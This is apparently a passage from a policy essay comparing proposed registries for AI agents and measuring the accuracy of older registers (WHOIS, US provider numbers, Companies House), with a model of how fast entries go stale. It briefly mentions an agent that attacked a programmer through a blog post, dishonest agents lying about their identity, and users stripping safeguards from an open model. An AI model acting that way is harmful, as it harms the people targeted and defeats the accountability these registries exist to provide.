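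According to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, each AIC has a single member, which can be another company, so the registry might lead a victim to a shell company. The agent's contracts also bind the AIC only if its compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. This reverses the A-corp rule and would protect Sato from the thief, but a supplier could deliver an oven and then learn that the proof was missing.

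Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented the plan to the public in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out the conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's firm is building it.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed something similar, and AI Frontiers reported in August that the country's Congress was considering it. A few US states, by contrast, have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. Pearson reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. An A-corp has money to lose only if it is funded, so the rules on capital and insurance may matter more than the rules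 on keys.

### Registering agents directly

Hadfield proposes a public registry of AI agents so that a person who wants to sue over an agent's actions can find out whom to sue and where to send the papers. Companies already have to register a legal address and someone to accept documents there. The registry would provide the same information for agents, whether the law holds the user, the developer or eventually the agent itself liable. Private registries could help their own members deal with each other, but someone harmed by an agent may not belong to the right one.

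She would also require anyone transacting with an agent to check its registration. Revoking the registration would then work as an off-switch, because law-abiding customers would have to stop dealing with the agent even if it kept running.

A workshop that Hadfield co-hosted in August produced a less strict version, which AI Frontiers published. An agent would get a pseudonymous identifier from a third-party registry that records who is responsible for it. It could also have a profile listing its models, its permissions and who granted them. A business could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask to see parts of the profile. This version would need no new law and could start sooner, but businesses would face no consequences for never checking.

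In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a voluntary registry that uses legal benefits to encourage people to register agents. It has three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration adds defined attributes and legal protections. Full registration requires someone to post a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside to meet claims, and accept a set method of resolving disputes. Werbach expects the registry's information to let insurers price the risks of agents, which would encourage more registration. The bond is the most useful part, because a victim could collect payment without a long search for the owner.

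*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, which would control agents as they act. An independent registry would record AI systems and data as legal objects linked to one or more identified people or companies. Each object would come with a legal document that software can apply before every action. The clinic's renewal agent, for example, might have one that allows renewals and forbids changes of dose. That rule is easy to automate, but many legal duties depend on words like "reasonable", which software can't apply as dependably. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice among their open questions.

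### A registry without owners and a registry of AI authors

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) mainly addresses the problem of people creating thousands of fake identities. Drake submitted the design as an individual Internet-Draft, which the IETF has not adopted. At the two strongest levels, each identity needs its own physical device, either a security chip in a computer or a hardware token. If a token cost $30, a thousand identities would cost $30,000. Agents without this hardware can register at lower levels, where extra identities cost much less.

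In Drake's proposed registry, competing registrars would enrol agents, and one organisation would keep the central list so that nobody could register the same chip twice. The registry wouldn't require a human behind each agent, and the central record couldn't include contact details for the agent's operator. With such a registry, Shambaugh might have learned that the agent that attacked him had also attacked another programmer in January, but he still wouldn't have known whose it was.

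The draft also rules out the off-switch that Hadfield wants. No authority can revoke an identity, and if a registrar loses its accreditation, its agents can move to another. This protects agents and their owners from a registry that abuses its power. Other services can refuse to deal with a fraudster's agent, but each has to learn about the fraud and decide for itself.

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a narrower register, for AI authors of scientific papers. Vidal and Monperrus had both worked on Project Rachel, an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers and was invited to review someone else's. Each AI author gets a number and a public page listing its model, version and human operator. The operator must log in with an ORCID iD, the identifier researchers use to link themselves to their work. A prototype is online, and Vidal and Monperrus want a non-profit to run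 the permanent version.

The ORCID link makes someone accountable for fabricated data, but it does not prove that the iD belongs to a human. A person can get an ORCID iD by confirming an email address, and Vidal and Monperrus report that AI identities have obtained identifiers in systems meant for humans. Operators also decide when an AI has become a new author. Comparing the records of two AI authors could therefore be misleading, since one operator might register a new number with every model release while another keeps the same number for years.

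Vidal and Monperrus suggest that publishers could use the number to reject AI-written papers automatically. That would give operators a strong reason not to register. Shambaugh's project similarly rejected an agent that had openly said it was an AI.

### The EU database of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems used in eight listed areas before selling them or putting them into service. The areas include recruitment, education, creditworthiness and access to public benefits. The provider enters its own name and contact details, the system's name, intended purpose and status, a short description of the system's data and logic, and the countries where it is available. The provider must also upload the declaration that the system complies with the Act and, in most areas, the instructions for use. Under the 2024 text, a provider that judges a system in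 these areas not to be high-risk must still register it and summarize its reasons.

Deployers have to register only if they are public authorities or act on behalf of one. They identify themselves, link to the provider's entry and summarise their assessment of the system's effect on people's rights. A benefits office would therefore appear in the database but a private bank would not, so someone refused a loan could look up the software's maker but couldn't find out from the database that her bank was using it.

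Most entries are public. Entries for systems used in biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, register them at national level instead.

The database wouldn't cover most of the agents in the earlier cases. General shopping assistants, trading agents, coding agents and the agent that attacked Shambaugh all work outside the listed areas. The database would probably cover a European version of the credit agents that Guda and colleagues studied, but the entry would describe the product, not each running instance, its user or its permissions.

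The database has not yet been tested in practice, because the main duties for high-risk AI were postponed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

| Design | Unit registered | Human or company named | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
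| A-corp | Company that AIs run | Its human owners | State registry; trading partners check keys | Loss of assets; liability for partners who don't check |
| Hadfield | Agent | Whoever the law makes liable, which could be the agent | Public registry; trading partners | Loss of registration |
| AI Frontiers | Agent | Responsible party, behind a pseudonym | Third-party registry | None built in |
| Werbach | Agent | Bond stands behind it at the top level | Blockchain registry | Possible claim on the bond |
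| AULA | AI system or data | One or more people or companies | Independent registry; software checks each act | Loss of authority to act |
| Drake | Identity tied to a device or key | None required | Competing registrars | None; identity is permanent |
| AICID | AI author | Researcher with an ORCID iD | Proposed non-profit | Publishers can reject papers |
| EU database | High-risk AI system | Provider; public-sector deployer | Provider enters the data; national authorities enforce | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

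### Compulsory or voluntary registration

Arbel and colleagues think that many businesses would ask for A-corp credentials even if no law required it, because they want to have someone they can sue. They give four reasons why this wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian doesn't choose which robot hits her, so she can't ask for its credentials first. Dishonest agents can lie about who they are. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity, and some businesses would rather not ask questions that might lose them a sale. They want the law to eventually require both registration by agents and checks by the businesses that deal with them.

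ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, provides some evidence of what happens when registration is voluntary, open and cheap. It has one registry for identities and another for feedback from clients. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each agent is a transferable token pointing to a file that describes the agent, and that the pointer can be blank at first. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found 21,872 addresses leaving feedback, 7% of the number that had registered agents, which implies about 310,000 registering addresses. On one blockchain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 pieces of feedback, about 274 each. On another, a single address had written all the feedback. The paper concludes that these registries "certify that a record exists rather than that it means anything". Other voluntary schemes could have the same problem, though Werbach's bond would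 make a full registration harder to fake.

A universal rule needs a definition of the agents it covers. Arbel and colleagues refer to agents taking "public-facing" actions in one place and "economically significant" ones in another. The matplotlib agent would have had to register under the first description but perhaps not under the second, since it wrote a blog post and made no purchases. Arbel and colleagues also offer a lighter rule for finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and activities like driving, where accidents involve strangers.

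At 200 milliseconds each, 2,000 checks a day would take less than seven minutes. The duty to check could burden a small shop much more than the checks themselves. If the shop shares liability for every unregistered agent it serves, it needs a way to recognise agents that pose as people, and the simplest is to make every customer prove they are human. It would therefore be hard in practice to avoid placing a new burden on people shopping for themselves, although Arbel and colleagues say their rules would place none. AI Frontiers acknowledges that identity systems can create this kind of friction.

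Small developers could also reasonably object that registration would burden them more than large companies. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance software over millions of agents, while a student who builds a useful agent in a weekend may decide not to release it. The EU lowers its fines for small firms but still requires them to do the paperwork. Werbach's levels are a better answer, because a developer could begin with just an identifier and post a bond only when the agent did riskier work.

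For open-source agents, the duty to register should fall on whoever runs the agent. The people who publish the code usually don't know who has downloaded it and can't switch off the copies. Training models to identify themselves wouldn't solve the problem either, because users could remove that training. Arbel and colleagues point to a public version of an OpenAI model from which users have removed most of the safeguards. A compulsory scheme must also let individuals register agents they run at home, so that they aren't forced to rent them from a company.

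The main argument against compulsory registration is that criminals would ignore it and the burden would fall on honest people. Supporters reply that an unregistered agent would have trouble opening a bank account or renting computing power, and could therefore do less damage. This reply is convincing where a few regulated businesses control access to something the agent needs, but weaker where the agent can use cryptocurrency. AI Frontiers warns that strict controls on ordinary payments could push agents towards less regulated systems. US federal proposals have so far been modest. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft AI AGENT Act that would have NIST identify standards for authenticating agents to online platforms.

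Requiring registration where the risk is high seems the best of the three options. Banks, pharmacies and companies that rent out computing power already check their customers or suppliers, and could refuse unregistered agents without questioning everyone who visits a website. Elsewhere, legal benefits and cheaper insurance could encourage voluntary registration. The pharmacist would then know whom to contact about the clinic's agent. The register would help Shambaugh only if GitHub chose to require registration and the agent's owner admitted that it was an agent.

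## How accurate older registers are

Most of the proposed public registers of agents do not exist yet, so nobody can measure their accuracy. Registers of website owners, health providers and companies are much older, and investigators have checked some of their records. In one study, fewer than a quarter of website owners' records passed every test. In another, almost half of health providers' records contained an error.

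### Website owners

Anyone who registers a domain name, such as example.com, has to give a name and a postal address. For many years the public could look up these details through a service called WHOIS. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, paid NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to check the details. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) used a sample of 1,419 domains from 16 countries to represent about 101 million names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz.

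A record had to pass three tests to count as fully accurate:

1. The postal address was deliverable.
2. An independent source, such as a phone book, linked the name to the address.
3. The registrant, when contacted, confirmed registering the domain and said that every detail was correct.

Only 22.8% of records passed all three tests, and 7.8% failed all three. The share that passed rose to 46.5% when NORC ignored small mistakes and accepted any record that had let its staff find the registrant.

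Some of the other 77% of records may have been accurate. In about a quarter of all records, the address was deliverable and the researchers had linked or located the registrant, but could not get an interview. Some of these people probably did not want to take part in a survey. About 29% of records had a more serious fault, such as an undeliverable address or a registrant the researchers could not trace. That 29% is a better estimate than 77% of how often the register would have failed someone with a complaint.

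The measured error rate depends heavily on how thoroughly investigators check. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office searched the same kind of records for missing or obviously false details and found them in nearly 5%. That method catches "1 Mucky Road, Mucksville", an address in NORC's sample, but misses a real address that belongs to somebody else. An agent registry that only checked whether the owner field contained a plausible name would likewise miss a real name that wasn't the owner's.

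ICANN later ran surveys with an easier test. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry, reports that 97% of records in one survey had at least one working phone number or email address. Only 65% had working phone, email and postal details for all three contacts. The survey did not check whether the details belonged to the registrant, so it can't show that accuracy had improved since 2010. A working email address is enough to warn someone that their website has been hacked, but it doesn't prove who they are.

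After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, registrars hid most individual owners' names and addresses, and ICANN paused its accuracy surveys. Hiding these details may have removed one reason for giving false ones, because NORC had found people who gave partial information to keep their address off a public page. However, outsiders can no longer spot a false entry by reading it, and a study like NORC's would be much harder to repeat, so the overall effect on accuracy is unclear.

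### Health providers

Pharmacists use the US register of provider numbers to identify prescribers. To check its accuracy, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services took a random sample of 170 people from the 987,266 who appeared in both this register and Medicare's enrolment database, showed them their own entries and asked which were wrong. *Improvements Needed to Ensure Provider Enumeration and Medicare Enrollment Data Are Accurate* (2013) reports that 48% of the 126 who answered found at least one error in the provider register. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 57%. The rate for the enrolment database was higher, at 58%.

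Most of the errors were in addresses. About a third of the providers had a wrong mailing address in the register and a third had a wrong practice address, while 4% had a wrong main licence number. Nobody reported a wrong name or provider number. A pharmacist could usually have used the register to find out which doctor a number belonged to, but an investigator trying to visit the doctor would often have gone to the wrong building.

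The true error rate may have been higher, since providers with outdated addresses were harder to reach and some of them may be among the 44 who didn't answer. The inspectors also compared the two databases and found at least one mismatched detail for 97% of providers. Practice addresses didn't match for 89%, even though the inspectors compared only postal codes. Comparing two official records of the same person is therefore a poor check unless someone finds out which record is right.

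The problem seems to have lasted. Between 2016 and 2018, the federal agency that runs Medicare reviewed the online directories of private Medicare plans and found errors in roughly half of the listed locations. The figures can't show a trend, because these directories are separate from the national register and the review counted errors by location rather than by provider record.

### UK companies

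Companies House keeps the register of about 5.5 million UK companies, and until recently it accepted the names of directors and owners without checking their identity. Global Witness' *Revealed*, an analysis from before this changed, found 336,224 companies that declared no controlling owner, which is legal if no individual owns more than 25%. It also found 6,711 companies whose owner controlled more than 100 companies. Such an owner might be a nominee, a person who lends their name to the real controller. These figures help identify entries that may be false, but they don't measure how many were.

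Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before taking up the role. Existing directors had to do so by their company's next annual filing, and the owners the law calls "people with significant control" have similar duties. Directors and owners can prove their identity through a government login service or an authorised firm. Each person gets a personal code to use for every position they hold.

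Progress on identity verification was slow at first. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. By the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had supplied a verified identity, according to Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*. By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. The 11.9% of companies that had not met the requirements, including that 11.4%, would come to about 650,000.

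These percentages all measure the share of people or companies that completed a check, not the accuracy of the register. A verified director may still have no real control of the company. Measuring accuracy would require picking companies at random and finding out who runs them, which is much harder than phoning a domain owner.

Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) better shows what was wrong with the old entries. In the year to March 2026 the registrar blocked 26,797 suspicious filings, up from 10,588 the year before, though better detection could explain much of the rise. It also removed personal data used without consent from 77,900 incorporation documents. By contrast, NORC had found no stolen identities among the 529 domain registrants it interviewed. Stealing a name is probably more worthwhile when the thief can use it to register a company that can open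 a bank account or borrow money.

### Causes of error and what fixed them

Some entries are wrong from the start. In the provider register, 27 of the 96 wrong items that doctors identified had never been correct, and another 18 were partly wrong, for example because of a typing error. Checking items at entry is the obvious remedy, but the register provides only limited evidence that it works. Staff verified only the Social Security numbers, and inspectors found no errors in them. They also found no errors in names, which nobody had verified, and names and Social Security numbers both change much less often than addresses.

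The UK's identity checks should work well against invented directors, who have no documents or face to show, but how well they work depends on who does them. Companies House describes three connected companies that had registered more than 11,000 companies for overseas clients without proper checks. Many of those 11,000 had no real presence in the UK. The High Court has since closed down the three companies that registered them.

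Registrants also make false entries out of honest confusion. More than a fifth of the registrants NORC interviewed had never heard of WHOIS. Some left the registrant's name blank or wrote "self", then gave full details in the administrative contact box. A clearer form would fix this and would cost less than an identity check.

Other entries were correct when made but had gone out of date. Outdated information accounted for 51 of the 96 wrong items in the provider register, and failing to report a move was the most common error that domain owners admitted to. US providers must legally report changes within 30 days, but this didn't keep the register current. The staff had trouble reaching providers and did not treat old contact details as a reason to deactivate a number. Medicare's enrolment database had a stronger rule, under which providers who ignored a request to reconfirm their details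 could lose the right to bill. But these requests generally came only every five years, and the inspectors found that the agency had told its contractors to skip most checks, a finding the agency disputed.

Compulsory rechecking has worked better in the UK. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data after identity checks, and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. These numbers are small compared with the 12 million verified appointments, but the checks gave people a reason to look at entries they might otherwise have ignored for years.

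A recheck can also fail if it relies on the entry being checked. When US records suggested that a doctor had died, staff wrote to the address in the register. If anyone replied that there had been a mistake, the doctor's number stayed active. A criminal who had taken over a dead doctor's identity and changed the address could therefore have kept the number active by writing back.

Nominees are the hardest problem because every detail of their entry can be true. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes real people, often recruited through Facebook, who act as directors of companies they don't control. It predicted that fraudsters would recruit more of them once identity checks made inventing directors harder. Early signs fit this prediction. In Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*, the fraud expert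 Graham Barrow says that people are paid £500 to become a "ghost director", and that the number of British proxies for overseas owners has already risen significantly. This is his impression, and no survey has confirmed the size of the increase.

Looking for patterns across entries seems to catch nominees better than checking each person. In March 2026, Companies House discovered that criminals had paid people in a Northern Irish community for their personal details and used those details to set up companies. It flagged every application from the area for extra checks, and says this stopped the immediate risk. The method needs staff who can investigate, and more careful criminals could evade it by spreading their recruits across the country.

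Website owners can legally use a similar arrangement. About 15% of domains in NORC's sample listed a privacy or proxy service instead of the person using the domain. These records were the most accurate, because such a service has no reason to hide its own address. An agent registry made up of similar records could also be highly accurate, yet contain no information a victim could use to identify the real owner.

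Duplicate records are another source of error. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom’s People with Significant Control register*, found several records for the same person or company, often because a change of address or shareholding had created a new one. They matched companies by company number, but had to rely on automatically generated identifiers for people. Duplicates make it hard to count how many companies one person controls, and that count is one of the best ways to spot a nominee. A permanent personal code should help, as long as investigators can use it to link the records.

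Finally, an entry can stay wrong because nobody has a reason to correct it. NORC spoke to people who had sold a business and were waiting for its domain to expire. An owner's postal address can be wrong for ten years without affecting the website. Owners have a stronger reason to quickly correct the registration's list of servers that direct visitors to the site, because the site stops working if those details are wrong.

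Penalties can give directors a reason to comply. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the agency's first convictions under the new rules, in September. One director verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before she appeared in court. The three fines ranged from £80 to £307 before costs, less than the £500 a nominee can reportedly earn. Such fines may prompt a forgetful director to act, but they are unlikely to deter a fraudster. Companies House also plans to mark overdue companies on the public register, which could matter more because banks and customers would see the warning.

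A correct register entry can become wrong if other people are able to edit it. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Companies House WebFiling security issue* describes a flaw, introduced in October 2025 and found in March 2026, that may have let logged-in users change other companies' details. Companies House had no evidence at that stage that anyone had done so. It was asking directors to prove their identity during those five months, but the flaw made the name on a filing weaker evidence of who had submitted it than it seemed.

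### How quickly a register goes out of date

A simple model shows how often a registry needs to recheck its entries. Suppose an entry is correct at the time of a check, and that changes then happen at random at an average rate of h a year. The chance that nothing has changed after t years is e^(−ht), so the chance that the entry is out of date is 1 − e^(−ht). Averaging this over the T years between checks gives the share of entries that are out of date at a typical moment:

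S = 1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

If h is 0.3, an entry changes about three times in ten years. With yearly checks, hT is also 0.3, so S is 1 − 0.259/0.3, or about 14%. If a deployer reconfigures an agent once a month, h is 12.

| Time between checks | Out of date, h = 0.3 | Out of date, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 48% | 98% |
| One year | 14% | 92% |
| Three months | 4% | 68% |
| One month | 1% | 37% |
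| One week | 0.3% | 11% |
| One day | 0.04% | 2% |

In the model, each check finds and corrects every error, nobody updates the entry between checks, and an outdated entry never becomes true again by accident. Records would be more accurate than these figures if owners reported changes promptly, and less accurate if people clicked "confirm" without reading. Changes may also follow a schedule. If the clinic updated its agent on the first of every month and checked the record immediately after every third update, the record would be out of date for two months in every three, or 67% of the time.

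The formula covers only information that was once true. For checks every five years, it gives 48%. This matches the error rate in the provider register only by coincidence, because many of the wrong items in that register had never been right.

Quarterly reviews are good enough for a business address but too infrequent for an agent's settings. If entries change monthly, a company would have to check each one about every 15 hours to keep more than 99% of them current. For 1,000 agents, at five minutes per check, that would take roughly 50,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 30 full-time employees.

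It is far better for the software that changes an agent to update the agent's record at the same time. If each update took ten seconds to reach the registry, the entry for an agent that changed 12 times a year would be out of date for a total of two minutes a year. Staff would still need to look for changes made without that software.

Some fields in an agent's record change more slowly than others. On Moltbook, researchers found that about one in seven of the owners' X handles they checked no longer worked. If those records were four months old on average, this implies an h of about 0.46, and yearly checks would leave about 20% of them out of date. This rate of change is closer to that of a business address than that of an agent's settings, so a registry could reasonably ask owners to reconfirm their contact details every few months.

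### Where agents are different

The number of agents could overwhelm methods that work for companies. The UK registered about 815,000 new companies in the year to March 2026. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents in its database within days of opening, even if most never posted. Companies House can send a letter to every director who files late, but a registry of agents may have to rely on automatic checks and investigate only a few owners.

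Agents can also disappear before anyone can check them. NORC's interviewers made their calls over about five months, and the HHS inspectors needed four months to collect 126 answers, but an agent instance may exist for ten minutes. To measure how accurate its entry is, researchers would have to test the instance while it was running or compare the entry with a log that the owner couldn't alter. Once the instance has finished, its entry can't go out of date in the usual sense, but it must still correctly show who was using the instance at the time.

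Copies of an agent can share a key, unlike company directors, who each have their own face. Copying also repeats errors. If a company creates 5,000 agents from 50 templates, with 100 agents each, one wrong owner in a template makes 100 entries wrong. A random sample of 100 agents has about a 13% chance of including none from the faulty template. It would be better to check all 50 templates and then a sample of the agents made from each. Correcting a template could then fix all 100 entries at once, whereas the entries for 100 directors who have moved house must be corrected separately.

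The greatest advantage of an agent registry is that a computer can check an entry every time someone relies on it. A pharmacy's system could look up a clinic's agent at each request, as it would check a token, whereas people don't contact a website's owner before loading a page.

Even so, a live query to a licensing board will return an old address if the doctor never reported moving. An agent registry that takes owners' names from Companies House will also copy the names of any nominees. The pharmacy could confirm within a second that an agent's permission was current and that its owner was a registered company, but still not know who controlled that company.
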